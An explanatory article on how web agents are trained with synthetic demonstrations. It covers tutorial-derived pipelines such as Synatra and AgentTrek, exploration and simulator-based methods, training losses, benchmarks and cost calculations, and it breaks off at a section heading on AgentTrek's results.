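# Training web agents on synthetic demonstrations made from tutorials and live websites

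## What is a demonstration for a web agent, and why manufacture one?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a user's instruction. It reads a description of the current page, writes a short command such as a click or a line of typing, then reads a description of the resulting page and repeats the process until it issues a command to stop. Language models learn most of their skills from text written by people, and very little of that text records step by step what someone did in a browser. Researchers therefore train web agents on demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a record of how to carry it out. People can record demonstrations, but this is slow and costs money. Since about 2024, several research groups have instead used models to produce them, and these are called synthetic demonstrations.

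A small shopping task shows the parts. Suppose a customer asks an agent to put an HP inkjet fax machine in the cart and report the price. The agent searches the shop, and the page of results reaches it in roughly this form:

```
[1744] link 'HP 640 Inkjet Fax Machine'
[1749] StaticText '$279.49'
[1757] button 'Add to Cart'
[1761] button 'Add to Compare'
```

This is an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements, and the number in front of each element is an identifier that the agent can use in a command. The excerpt shortens one that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, put in their agents' prompt; the task around it is an illustration. In their command language a complete attempt might run:

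```
type [386] [HP inkjet fax machine] [1]
click [1757]
click [1602]
stop [$279.49]
```

The first command types the product's name into the search box and presses Enter (indicated by the final 1). The second clicks "Add to Cart" on the page above, and the third opens the cart to check that the machine is in it. The stop action ends the attempt and returns the price.

An observation is what the agent receives at one step. The tree is popular because raw pages are very long. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) reports that a page on ServiceNow, a workplace platform, contains between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of HTML even after basic cleaning. Other agents work mainly from screenshots. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) drew numbered boxes around the clickable parts of the screenshot so that the agent could pick one by its number. A trajectory is the sequence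 of observations and actions in one attempt. A demonstration is an instruction together with a trajectory, or with one step of it, that a model trains to imitate.

### From a trajectory to training examples

Formally the agent is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action. Write g for the instruction, oₜ for the observation at step t, and hₜ for the history, meaning some record of the steps before t. With small changes to the notation of Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, the policy is

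π(aₜ | g, hₜ, oₜ)

which is the probability of action aₜ given those three things. The history has to be there because a page seldom reveals how the agent got to it. A results page can look much the same before and after a click on "Add to Cart", and an agent with no record of its own click might order two fax machines. Designs differ in how much they keep. Ou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Synatra*, keep only the past actions, while He and colleagues keep every past action and the three most recent observations, on the grounds that a long series of old pages may confuse the agent.

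Supervised fine-tuning takes an existing language model and adjusts its parameters so that the demonstrated actions become more probable. For a trajectory of n actions, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

L = − [ log π(a₁ | g, h₁, o₁) + … + log π(aₙ | g, hₙ, oₙ) ]

or in words, the summed negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. Say the model gives the four commands above probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99. The terms are then 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.01, about 1.03 in all, and two thirds of the total comes from the second command, where training has most to correct. Since an action is really a string of tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Many pipelines also have the model write a reasoning trace before each action, a sentence or more that explains the choice, and the trace then enters the loss in the same way. The instruction and the page do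 not: Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, compute the loss on the model's response alone.

The formula has no term for task success, so a mistaken click in a demonstration counts as much as a correct one. The error rate of the data therefore matters a good deal.

Each term of the sum depends only on the instruction, the history so far, one observation and one action. A trajectory of n actions therefore yields n training examples, four in the case of the fax machine. The roughly 10,000 demonstrations of Murty and colleagues became about 100,000 examples, and the 2,322 trajectories of Lù and Reddy became 16,353. Published counts of demonstrations are not always comparable, because Ou and colleagues call a single step with its context a demonstration. Their 100,000 demonstrations amount to about as many training examples as the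 10,000 of Murty and colleagues.

### Single steps and whole tasks

An agent can be right at nearly every step and still fail almost half its tasks. If it acts correctly with probability p at each step, errors are independent, and any error is fatal, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore completes a 12-step task with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to be right 99.1% of the time at each step. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gave this as a reason why trial and error works poorly for tasks like booking a flight, where one mistake can spoil the whole sequence.

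*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu et al., 2023) reports both step and task success rates for the same model. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model chose both the right element and the right operation at 52.0% of steps, and got every step right in 5.2% of tasks. For a seven-step task, close to the dataset's average of 7.3, the formula would predict about 1%, so errors are not independent. They are probably concentrated in the harder tasks, with none in some short, easy ones, but the step success rate is still ten times the task success rate.

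Step accuracy also overstates an agent's ability because the test of Deng and colleagues supplies the recorded page and history at each step, whatever the model answered before, so the agent never has to deal with a page that its own mistake produced. Training on the loss above has the same limitation. In some respects, though, the measure is too strict. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which tested an agent on this dataset, reports that a click on a functionally identical element counts as wrong if the element lies deeper in the page's structure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a second valid route through the site can also count as wrong. On a working site, an agent can also recover from a mistake by pressing the back button, which the formula rules out. The 54% figure is best taken only as an illustration of how fast small errors add up.

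### Why human recordings run short

Mind2Web is also the human-collected dataset that Ou and colleagues compared with their synthetic data. It has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, and 1,009 of those tasks, from 73 sites, are for training. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed tasks and then performed the ones that the researchers accepted. Recording was laborious because at each step a worker had to select an element in the browser and choose an operation in a second window before the software carried it out. The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings, discarded 61, reworded the instruction in 390 of the rest and cut unnecessary steps from 187. Workers received $0.80 for each approved task, which doesn't include the cost of the training material, the qualification test or the researchers' time.

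More money would buy more tasks of this kind, but some tasks are hard to record at any price. Ou and colleagues observe that a person needs a real PayPal account with a subscription history to demonstrate how to cancel a recurring PayPal payment. Mind2Web's workers used anonymous accounts to avoid entering private information. For steps with consequences, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, their software offered a "Click (Fake)" option, which it recorded as an ordinary click but never executed. This protected the websites and their users, but the recording cannot show what the site would have done next.

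One way around the problem is to build a private copy of a site and fill it with past activity. The shop in WebArena has a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so the question of when she last bought shampoo has an answer. But someone has to build each copy, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that modern websites are very difficult to replicate in full.

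Recordings also go out of date. Xue and colleagues examined 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after the dataset appeared and found that 47% were invalid or had recordings that no longer matched the site. Developers therefore have to update a collection of human demonstrations as well as expand it, and Murty and colleagues call the job of covering every use of every website "never-ending".

Agents that imitate a narrow collection of demonstrations can pick up its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained some agents to imitate ten human demonstrations per task, then had them learn by trial and error. On a task that required ticking many boxes, these agents tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes varied. Mind2Web is also weak on how tasks end. Ou and colleagues note that its recordings include no questions that call for a written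 answer and do not specify when to stop, so a model trained only on them gets no practice with the last command in the fax machine example.

### Teachers and students

The alternative is to let a model do the recording. The model that produces the demonstrations is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. In Lù and Reddy's tests, the teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, completed 51.2% of WebArena tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, completed 31.0% before any extra training. The usual reasons for training a student, even when the teacher can already do the tasks, are practical. The large model is expensive to run and works only through its owner's servers, so the user's data go there too, while a small model can run on the user's own machine.

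The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student. Murty and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on demonstrations it had produced itself, and it improved.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most results come from a few benchmarks, and a percentage means little unless the reader knows which benchmark produced it. Mind2Web is the only one of the six below that mainly scores single steps. A program compares each predicted action with the recorded one, and a task counts as complete only if every step matches.

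Three other benchmarks use programs to check finished tasks. MiniWoB++, from Liu and colleagues, consists of toy tasks, such as ticking named boxes or handling a mock inbox, on a page of 160 by 210 pixels. Its software returns success or failure at the end of each task. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, which are private copies that researchers can run and reset. The sites are a shop, its administration panel, a forum and a code-hosting service, alongside a map and an encyclopedia. Programs inspect the agent's answer or the state of the site, and a language model compares the wording of some free-text answers. Computer science students completed 78% of a sample of the tasks. WorkArena covers 33 kinds of office task on ServiceNow, such as filtering a list or ordering a laptop, in 19,912 variants, and its checks include queries to the platform's database. Its successor, *WorkArena++*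 (2024), relabelled these tasks L1 and added two harder levels, L2 and L3. Many tables of results use these labels.

The remaining two benchmarks use live sites, which are public websites in ordinary use. Researchers can't access these sites' databases, and answers change from week to week. WebVoyager, from He and colleagues, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, none of which requires a login. The researchers could give a stable list of correct answers for only 22.3% of the tasks. Either people or a judge decide whether the agent finished each task. A judge is a model that decides whether a trajectory fulfils its instruction, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4V working from screenshots. Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Here too, either people or a judge decide whether the agent finished each task. The judge, named WebJudge, first lists what the task requires and then picks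 out the relevant screenshots.

### Four routes to a synthetic demonstration

Lù and Reddy describe human data collection as involving someone to design the task, someone to perform it and someone to check the result. Synthetic pipelines give some or all of these jobs to models. The pipelines differ mainly in where the task comes from and whether they open a real web page.

- Write it from text: a model turns a tutorial into a series of commands and makes up the web pages that would appear between them, as in the work of Ou and colleagues.
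- Replay a tutorial: an agent follows the tutorial's steps on the real site while software records each page and action, which is the method of a pipeline named AgentTrek.
- Explore, then label: an agent wanders through a site with no set task, and a model afterwards writes the instruction that its actions would have fulfilled, as Murty and colleagues do.
- Propose, then attempt: a model invents tasks for a site, an agent tries them, and a judge keeps the attempts that appear to have succeeded, which is how Lù and Reddy built their dataset.

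## How can a tutorial become training data without opening a browser?

The instruction "enter the keyword" is enough for readers of wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, because they have the page in front of them and know what they are looking for. A demonstration for training a web agent needs an actual keyword, a page with a search box, and the identifier of that box. Ou and colleagues used a language model to invent these details in Synatra, a pipeline they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Synatra produced about 100,000 demonstrations without operating any websites.

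The raw material is "indirect knowledge", meaning any information that would help with a task but doesn't pair a situation with the right action. There are three kinds. Procedural knowledge is a list of steps, such as those in a tutorial. Environment knowledge describes what an action does, for instance that clicking "Cancel" opens a pop-up window. An ungrounded observation is a page with no task attached, such as a saved product page.

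A Synatra demonstration consists of a task, the actions so far, the current page and the next action. Synatra can take the task and actions from a tutorial and use a model to generate the page. It can also start from a saved web page, in which case the model generates the task, the previous actions and the next action. Synatra has no separate method for using environment knowledge, though tutorials contain a good deal of it.

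### Rewriting an article as a program

wikiHow covers pizza as well as PayPal, so the pipeline begins by selecting articles. Ou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the title of each one, along with six worked examples, and asked whether the task needs only the screen of a computer or phone. Changing the wallpaper on Linux Mint qualifies. Restarting a frozen iPad doesn't, because someone has to press its buttons. About 25,000 articles passed.

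A model then rewrites each article as a short program. One article explains how to enable Google Chat inside Gmail on an iPhone. The reader opens the Gmail app, taps the three-line menu, taps Settings, picks an account if there are several, and ticks the box next to "Chat". Without its comments, the rewritten version runs:

```
click("Menu Icon")
click("Settings")
click("jane.doe@gmail.com")
click("Check box next to Chat")
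stop("Google Chat activated for jane.doe@gmail.com")
```

The article's various verbs have all become `click`, and its unspecified account now belongs to Jane Doe. Ou and colleagues explicitly ask for concrete, realistic values in every step and for those values to stay the same throughout. They rule out boilerplate such as email@example.com, although Jane's address is only slightly less generic. When an article offers several methods, the model picks the most common one, and it writes out repeated steps in full.

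Ou and colleagues instruct the model to assume that every phone or desktop program has a web version, and to skip installation and login, so a tutorial for the Gmail iPhone app becomes a demonstration in a browser. They argue that the resulting procedures are accurate because people wrote and verified the tutorials. But people verified these steps in the iPhone app, and nothing in the pipeline checks that Gmail has the same menu in a browser. The Linux Mint wallpaper tutorial presumably becomes a demonstration in a web application that has never existed.

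In the finished training example, the program serves as the record of past actions. For the third step above it would look roughly like this, with identifiers and comments made up for illustration:

```
website = "mail.google.com"
observation = "... [31] link 'jane.doe@gmail.com' ..."
objective = "Enable Google Chat for jane.doe@gmail.com"

def solve():
    # sub-task 1: find the account's settings
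    # step 1: open the menu
    click(element_id="12")
    # step 2: open Settings
    click(element_id="18")

    # step 3: Settings lists two accounts, and the task names this one
    click(element_id="31")
    # step summary: choose Jane's account
```

Everything above the blank line inside the function is the prompt. The last three lines are the response the student has to produce: a reason, an action and a summary. At later steps the summary replaces the reason, because the reason may refer to details of a page that the student no longer sees.

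### Writing the page in between

For a randomly chosen pair of consecutive actions, a model receives the task, the actions up to that point and the next action. It writes the HTML of the page that should appear between the two actions. The page has to show the effects of earlier actions, such as text the agent has entered in a search box, and include the element that the next action needs, in this case an entry for Jane's account. The model marks that element with the label "next-action-target-element" to specify where on the page the action takes place. The pipeline later removes the label because it would reveal the correct answer.

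Ou and colleagues ask for around 80 elements, at least 20 of them interactive, and at least 3,000 tokens of HTML. This is much smaller than a real ServiceNow page. They didn't consider high fidelity necessary, and their student model could process only 4,096 tokens at a time anyway.

Writing one page at a time also avoids the difficult problem of keeping a task's invented pages consistent. The student sees no past pages, so two pages from the same task never appear together, and it doesn't matter if the menu changes between them. The drawback is that a demonstration never includes the page its action leads to.

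### Starting from a real page

The other route begins with ClueWeb, a collection of saved HTML from more than 10 billion web pages. Most of these pages offer little to do except read. In a random sample that Ou and colleagues inspected, 69.1% of pages came from domains that appeared only once. They observe that rare domains tend to be less interactive, news articles for example, while common ones such as Amazon and Reddit have more to click on. They therefore chose pages with the formula

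P′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T)

where pᵢ is the original probability of drawing a page from domain i, P′ᵢ is the adjusted probability, and T is a setting called the temperature. They set T to 0.6, which makes the exponent 1/T about 1.67.

Suppose three domains have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raised to the power 1.67, these become 0.315, 0.134 and 0.068, and dividing each by their total, 0.518, gives new shares of 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. A temperature of 1 would have left the shares unchanged, and a higher one would have made them more even. The method therefore makes the sample of websites less diverse. A domain with 100 pages becomes about 2,150 times as likely to be chosen as a domain with one page, up from 100 times. Ou and colleagues describe the method as a way to diversify the sample, and it may well diversify the kinds of interaction.

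The model then receives part of the page's accessibility tree, lists eight categories of task for the site, and develops several of them into concrete tasks. The prompt specifies histories of different lengths, from no past actions to about ten. For an Amazon page, one task was to search for fitness trackers. The imagined user has opened the menu, scrolled, and clicked "Sports & Outdoors", and the next action is to type "fitness trackers" into the search box.

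The first action in that history, however, is `go_forward()`, the browser's forward button, with a comment that the user is opening the shop's main page. A browser that has just opened has no page to go forward to. Ou and colleagues had banned `goto` and `new_tab` as first steps, and the model apparently generated this action as a substitute. The error does limited damage because the history is part of the prompt, not the response. The next action matters more, and nobody has tried it on the site. Ou and colleagues say that procedures generated this way are hallucinated.

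### What the filters can see

Two filters clean up the results. The first discards an example if the action is not in the permitted set, if the target element is missing from the page, or if the model left in an ellipsis or a placeholder from the prompt.

The second filter is meant to catch actions that are well formed but have no effect. A language model reads the page and the action and predicts the next page. If it predicts that the page will stay the same, the pipeline drops the example. A click on a plain heading would fail this test.

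An action can change the page and still be wrong. In the fax machine example, "Add to Compare" sits just below "Add to Cart". A demonstration with a click on "Add to Compare" would refer to a real element and change the page, so it should pass both filters and teach the student to compare fax machines when the customer wants to buy one. Synatra has no judge to decide whether an action serves the task. The second filter also relies on a predicted effect, since there is no site on which to try the click.

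### What CodeLlama learned

Ou and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a small model for writing code, on 99,920 of these examples. Its success rate rose from 0 to 6.28% on WebArena and from 23.04% to 38.20% on the toy tasks of MiniWoB++. On Mind2Web, its step accuracy rose from 6.62% to 15.85%. That last figure isn't comparable with most other Mind2Web scores because the researchers gave the model the visible part of the page instead of the usual shortlist of candidate elements.

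They report that the student surpassed GPT-3.5 on WebArena. It did, but GPT-3.5 scored 6.16%, and on 812 tasks the difference is a single task (51 against 50). Llama3-chat-70b, ten times larger and without this training, beat the student on all three benchmarks. The scores are now history in any case. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model in Lù and Reddy's 2026 tests completed about five times as many WebArena tasks. The breakdown of errors has aged better, because it gives a clearer idea of what the student picked up:

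| Error rate (%) | CodeLlama-7B before training | After training | Llama3-chat-70b | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on an element that isn't on the page | 94.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Invalid click or typing | 58.88 | 4.91 | 2.17 | 1.75 |
| Clicks something that can't be clicked | 100.00 | 5.77 | 3.40 | 5.34 |
| Types into something that isn't a text field | 32.62 | 4.34 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
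| Types the same text into the same field again | 46.32 | 6.79 | 44.72 | 26.85 |

Before training, nearly 95% of CodeLlama's actions referred to elements that did not exist, which is enough to explain its score of zero on WebArena. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning basic browser operations, such as copying an identifier from the page, clicking links and buttons, and typing into text fields. Invented pages can teach these skills because a made-up button works the same way in an accessibility tree as a real one.

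The student did better than GPT-4-turbo at avoiding repeated typing. In one WebArena task, both models had filled in the start and end dates for a refund report. GPT-4-turbo then entered the start date again, while the student clicked "Show Report". Ou and colleagues conclude that the data help a model recognise what it has already done. The demonstrations give it practice at this because every example lists the past actions with explanations, and the invented pages are supposed to show the effects of those actions.

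When every training set had 9,000 examples, a mixture of the two routes worked noticeably better than either route alone. This fits the idea that each route supplies what the other has to invent, with procedures coming from tutorials and page content from saved pages. The mixture might also have helped simply by covering a wider range of tasks. WebArena scores rose steadily as the training set grew from 18,000 to 50,000 and then 100,000 examples.

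The program format helped too. When Ou and colleagues converted 30,000 trajectories into ordinary prose, performance fell on both MiniWoB++ and WebArena. They suggest that programs represent a series of commands more naturally. But they tested this on a model made for code, so the advantage might be smaller for a general-purpose model.

Ou and colleagues added the three most relevant tutorials to Llama3.1-instruct-8B's prompt for each task. This improved its performance on WebArena only marginally, and training on the synthetic demonstrations worked substantially better. A model with a tutorial in its prompt must still work out which element each step refers to, and the demonstrations give it practice at this. Each demonstration cost only about three cents.

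### Simulators that respond to the agent

Synatra writes each page to fit an action it has already chosen. In later pipelines, the agent chooses an action first, and a model called a world model or simulator then writes the resulting page. This lets the agent make a mistake and see simulated consequences, and it lets a trajectory continue for many steps.

An ordinary language model can simulate web pages with suitable prompts. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) divided the simulation into stages. If the agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box, the simulator first predicts, in a short phrase, a page of search results. It then drafts the page's contents in free prose and converts the draft into a structured page with a position for every element. Fixed rules handle actions with predictable outcomes,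 such as scrolling. The teacher explores these pages without a set task, and a model writes the instruction afterwards.

Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, trained a simulator instead, using pages and actions recorded on WebArena's own sites. It let them search through many possible trajectories for one task, which is awkward on a real website because some actions can't be undone. At each point in the search, the agent proposes at least three actions, the simulator writes the resulting pages, and GPT-4 scores them for progress towards the goal. The search then continues from the action C with the highest value of

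U = v + ε √(ln n_P / n_C)

Here v is the average score of the branch, n_C is the number of visits to it, n_P is the number of visits to its parent (the point before it), and ε controls how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. With ε = 1 and nine visits to the parent, a branch that scores 0.6 after eight visits gets 1.12. A branch that scores 0.4 after one visit gets 1.88, so the search tries the second branch next.

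Gao and colleagues extract two kinds of demonstration from the finished tree. The first follows a direct path to a high-scoring page. In the second, the agent takes a poor branch, recognises the mistake, issues `go_back` and continues on the better path. GPT-4 writes the reflection that explains the return. These detours give the student practice in recovering from mistakes. Training on direct paths alone gave a success rate of 5.97%, and adding the detours raised it to 9.70%, though this presumably also meant more data. Training on detours alone gave 1.49%, and the agent tended to go back before it had made any progress.

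The full method used about 4,000 trajectories and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 2.24% to 14.93% on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. The map site has no scores, and the percentages fit a total of 134 tasks, so 14.93% means 20 completed tasks. Gao and colleagues stress that this beats the 11.19% scored by a student trained on 7,400 real trajectories from OS-Genesis, a pipeline that explores actual sites. But their own student had first trained on about 15,000 exercises in reading WebArena pages. When they gave the OS-Genesis student the same warm-up, it also scored 14.93%. Without the warm-up, the student trained on simulated trajectories scored slightly lower than the OS-Genesis student, at 9.70%. Simulation therefore performed about as well as real trajectories, which is still a good result because it used about half as many.

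Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, built a simulator on a much larger scale. It predicts

P(oₜ₊₁ | g, hₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

which is the probability of the next page given the instruction, the history, the current page and the action. Training works as it does for an agent, except that the loss now covers the page instead of the action. The training set has 1.06 million entries. More than half of them, about 548,000, are chat, question answering and verbal descriptions of changes to a page. Some 294,000 are short trajectories from crawlers that clicked at random on public websites, 38,000 come from agents that explored sites more purposefully, and 94,000 come from agents with set tasks. So somebody did open a browser, very many times, before anyone could do without one.

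To make demonstrations, Xiao and colleagues start with a concrete task, such as "Book a flight to London on March 15th", and make it vague, such as booking a flight somewhere at some time. An agent pursues the vague goal in the simulator, and a model writes a new concrete task based on what happened. The agent then attempts the new task, and the pipeline keeps only successful attempts. Choosing the details after the first attempt makes sense because the simulator generates flights as it runs, and a task fixed in advance might require one that never appears.

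Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 trajectories made in this way. Its score rose from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena and from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++. The 9.8% may be too low, because the untrained model's reported scores on four groups of WebArena sites average 12.4%. After training, the same average is 20.7%, which matches the overall score, so the real gain on WebArena could be closer to 8.3 points.

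### What an invented page can and cannot teach

There is fair evidence that simulated experience can replace real experience for some purposes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites Word2World, a project in which 1,000 simulated trajectories were as useful for training as 1,000 real ones. Wang and colleagues found that students trained on simulated pages outperformed students trained on the actual test sites with the same pipeline, and performed better when the interface changed. They attribute this kind of robustness to variety. A real shop has one layout, but a simulator can produce a new shop for every trajectory, so the student has to learn what shops have in common.

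An agent can't learn the peculiarities of a real site from an invented page, such as an unusual menu or an unexpected rule about returns, unless the simulator has already learned them. The uneven gains that Xiao and colleagues report are consistent with this limit but don't prove it. Qwen3-8B improved by 18.3 points on the forum and 12.0 on the code-hosting site, but by only 3.6 on e-commerce, and it fell by 0.7 on the remaining sites. They also report that their simulator is poor at detailed content such as scientific articles, so its pages may be poor practice for finding an answer in a long text.

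Agents have trouble learning about failure from a simulator as well. Xiao and colleagues found that their simulator produces overly optimistic results that fit whatever the agent has just done, so an agent that clicks the wrong button may still get the page the right one would have opened. Their filtering may contribute to this, because they removed every recorded action that left the page unchanged, which also removed the evidence that clicks sometimes do nothing. Keeping only the attempts judged successful offers limited protection, because the judge sees only simulated pages.

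Errors can also build up from page to page, which Gao and colleagues name as an open problem. To keep a site from changing at random, their simulator stores each page under its web address and reuses it whenever the agent returns. But a shopping cart usually keeps the same address whether it is empty or full, so an agent that looked at the cart, added the fax machine and looked again could find the cart still empty.

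*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes the general problem that "locally plausible pages" may contain "globally invalid workflows". To solve it, the pipeline generates the website before the trajectories. The website is a structure of pages, links, data records and rules for how actions change those records. The pipeline checks and repairs this structure before any agent trains on it, and measures progress from the stored data instead of asking a model to judge page text.

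## How are tutorials turned into recorded actions on a real interface?

An agent can follow a tutorial on the real website, so no pages have to be invented. If the tutorial mentions a menu that no longer exists, the agent won't find it, and if a click opens the wrong page, the recording shows that page. In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this guided replay. They collected tutorials from a huge archive of web text, had GPT-4o follow them in a browser, and recorded what happened. Later pipelines start from tutorial videos, in which a person has already carried out the steps, so the difficulty is working out what that person clicked and typed.

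### Finding tutorials among billions of web texts

Synatra's articles all came from wikiHow. Xu and colleagues instead searched for tutorials in RedPajama, a public collection of web text for training language models. Very few of its pages are tutorials, so they first applied the tests that needed the least compute.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Web texts in RedPajama | 20.8 billion |
| After rules on keywords, length and web address | 68.8 million |
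| After a trained classifier and removal of duplicates | 18.8 million |
| Tutorials used | 23,430 |
| Accepted trajectories | 10,398 |

The rules check each text for words such as "click", "button" and "Windows", a length of 200 to 5,000 words, and a web address containing a phrase like "how-to". On 285 texts that people had labelled, the rules kept 92.69% of the tutorials. They also let through a lot of other material. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini label 90,000 of the remaining texts as tutorials or not, and used the labels to train FastText, a small and very fast text classifier, which then sorted all 68.8 million remaining texts.

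Xu and colleagues don't explain how they narrowed 18.8 million tutorials to 23,430. Many must have been about phones or desktop programs, since the cost calculation in the paper's appendix puts the share of web tutorials at 27.5%. That would leave about 5.2 million, of which the researchers used fewer than one in 200. Money may have been the reason, since replaying all 5.2 million would have cost about $1.1 million at their prices. But the accepted trajectories come from only 127 websites, so the researchers probably selected by site as well. Without the criteria, it is hard to know which kinds of website are overrepresented in the data.

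### The standard template

GPT-4o mini rewrites each tutorial in a fixed format. For one of the tasks in the paper, a restaurant booking, the result would look roughly like this, with some details made up for illustration:

```
platform: Windows
target type: Web browser
target object: Chrome browser
target web URL: resy.com
task description: Book a table at a top Boston restaurant for April 22
prerequisites: A Resy account
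instructions:
  Step 1: Click the location field
  Step 2: Enter "Boston"
  Step 3: Select April 22 in the calendar
  Step 4: Choose a restaurant and a time
number of steps: 4
expected result: A confirmed reservation
```

The platform defaults to Windows and the browser to Chrome when a tutorial doesn't specify them. The address has to be the page where the task is done, usually not the page that published the tutorial. For example, a blog post about making slides vertical needs the address of Google Slides. If a page contains several tutorials, the model extracts only the first.

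The steps remain in ordinary words, unlike in Synatra, because the buttons are already on the website and the agent only has to find them.

### Replaying the steps

GPT-4o receives the completed template and starts at the target address. It works in BrowserGym, which connects language models to a Chromium browser. At each step, Xu and colleagues give it the page's accessibility tree and a screenshot of the visible part of the page, but not the full HTML.

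The agent then has to match the tutorial's words to an element on the page, which is called grounding. For the restaurant booking, it took the location field to be element 52 and wrote `click('52')`, then `fill('61', 'Boston')`. Playwright, a browser-control library, looked up each element on the page and carried out the command. In a second illustration in the paper, from the administration page of an online shop, the tutorial step uses the menu bar, element 122, but the command printed underneath is `click('119')`, which is the shop's logo. This is presumably a slip in the figure, but a replay agent could easily make the same mistake, and the command would run without an error.

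While the agent works, the software saves the screenshots, a video, the page's structure, the network traffic, the agent's reasoning, and the identity and coordinates of each element it uses. One replay can therefore train both text-based and vision-based models. The text-based model gets the accessibility tree and the Playwright command. The vision-based model gets the screenshot and the equivalent mouse or keyboard action, so `click('52')` becomes a click at a certain point on the screen. Each screenshot takes about 1,200 tokens for the vision model, compared with about 4,000 for a page's HTML.

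Finally, GPT-4o judges whether to keep each trajectory based on its task, reasoning and actions. The accepted trajectories average 12.1 steps.

### What the student gets to see

The teacher in a guided replay knows more than an ordinary web agent. With u for the tutorial's steps and the other symbols as before, its policy is

π(aₜ | g, u, hₜ, oₜ)

The student could train with or without u in its prompt. With u, it mostly practices matching written steps to elements on a page. Without u, it has to learn to work out the route that the teacher read in the tutorial, which is a more useful skill for someone who gives the agent only a goal.

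Xu and colleagues don't state whether the student's prompt included the step-by-step instructions or only the one-sentence task description. They write that a trajectory for fine-tuning consists of "task metadata", observations, reasoning and actions, and they list the step-by-step instructions as part of the metadata. Their comparison of datasets also describes AgentTrek as having both high-level and low-level instructions. This suggests that the prompt included the steps, but the "metadata" in it could have been just the task description.

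Some of the tutorial still reaches the student, because the teacher refers to it in its reasoning. In the restaurant booking, GPT-4o wrote that step 2 of the instructions required it to enter "Boston". A student trained on this sentence with only the goal in its prompt would learn to cite instructions it never received. A model could rewrite the reasoning from the student's point of view to avoid this, but the paper mentions no such step.

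### How much the tutorials helped

Xu and colleagues tested whether tutorials help by having agents attempt 400 tasks both with the full tutorial and with only the goal. The agents produced 208 successful trajectories with tutorials (52%) and 63 without (about 16%). The success rate more than tripled, rising by 36 percentage points, although the researchers describe this as a 23% improvement.

The written steps account for only part of the improvement, however. The tutorials also supplied the target address, so the guided agents began on the right page while the others had to find it. Xu and colleagues list this first among the reasons for the improvement, ahead of the help with planning and the directions through nested menus. The test shows that a complete tutorial is very helpful to the teacher, but not how much of the benefit comes from the human know-how in it. Measuring that would have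 required a third group of agents with the goal and the address but no steps.

### Why an accepted trajectory costs 55 cents

The published cost of $0.551 per trajectory includes the price of the failures. Xu and colleagues calculate it as

cost = (rewriting / web share) + (replay + judging) / acceptance rate

Rewriting 1,000 tutorials in the template costs $0.886. Only 27.5% of tutorials concern the web, so 1,000 usable ones cost $0.886 / 0.275, or $3.22. Replaying 1,000 tutorials costs $215.359 and judging the results costs $3.104, but the judge accepts only 39.9% of the attempts. The cost of 1,000 accepted trajectories is therefore

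0.886 / 0.275 + (215.359 + 3.104) / 0.399 = 3.22 + 547.53 = $550.75

Strictly, the first term should also be divided by the acceptance rate, because a rejected replay uses up a rewritten tutorial too, but this would add only about half a cent per trajectory. The value used for the acceptance rate affects the cost far more. The final counts, 10,398 trajectories from 23,430 tutorials, imply a rate of 44.4%, which would lower the cost to about 50 cents. The calculation also leaves out the search for tutorials and the researchers' time.

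Tutorials largely offset their own cost by raising the success rate. If every attempt costs the same, the success rates in the 400-task test imply a cost of about 42 cents per successful trajectory with a tutorial and $1.39 without one. By comparison, Mind2Web paid its workers 80 cents per task. AgentTrek costs about 4.6 cents per step, not much more than the three cents Ou and colleagues paid per step on an invented page.

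### A table for last April

About 33 of the 55 cents are spent on replays that the judge rejects. The restaurant booking was one of the failures. The agent set the location to Boston and opened the calendar, which showed October 2024. The tutorial was about a table for April 22, so the agent decided to go back to April. It miscalculated the gap as 18 months instead of six, and clicked a button to go back a month. At the next step it noted that it had clicked "Next month" by mistake. It then tried three more identifiers, at least two of which were not on the page, and the attempt failed at step nine.

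The agent made several mistakes, but even a perfect agent couldn't have booked the table. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the tutorial's age. Tutorials can go out of date even when the website hasn't changed, because their examples contain dates, products and events. Synatra would have avoided this problem because its model could write a calendar that showed April.

### What AgentTrek's students learned

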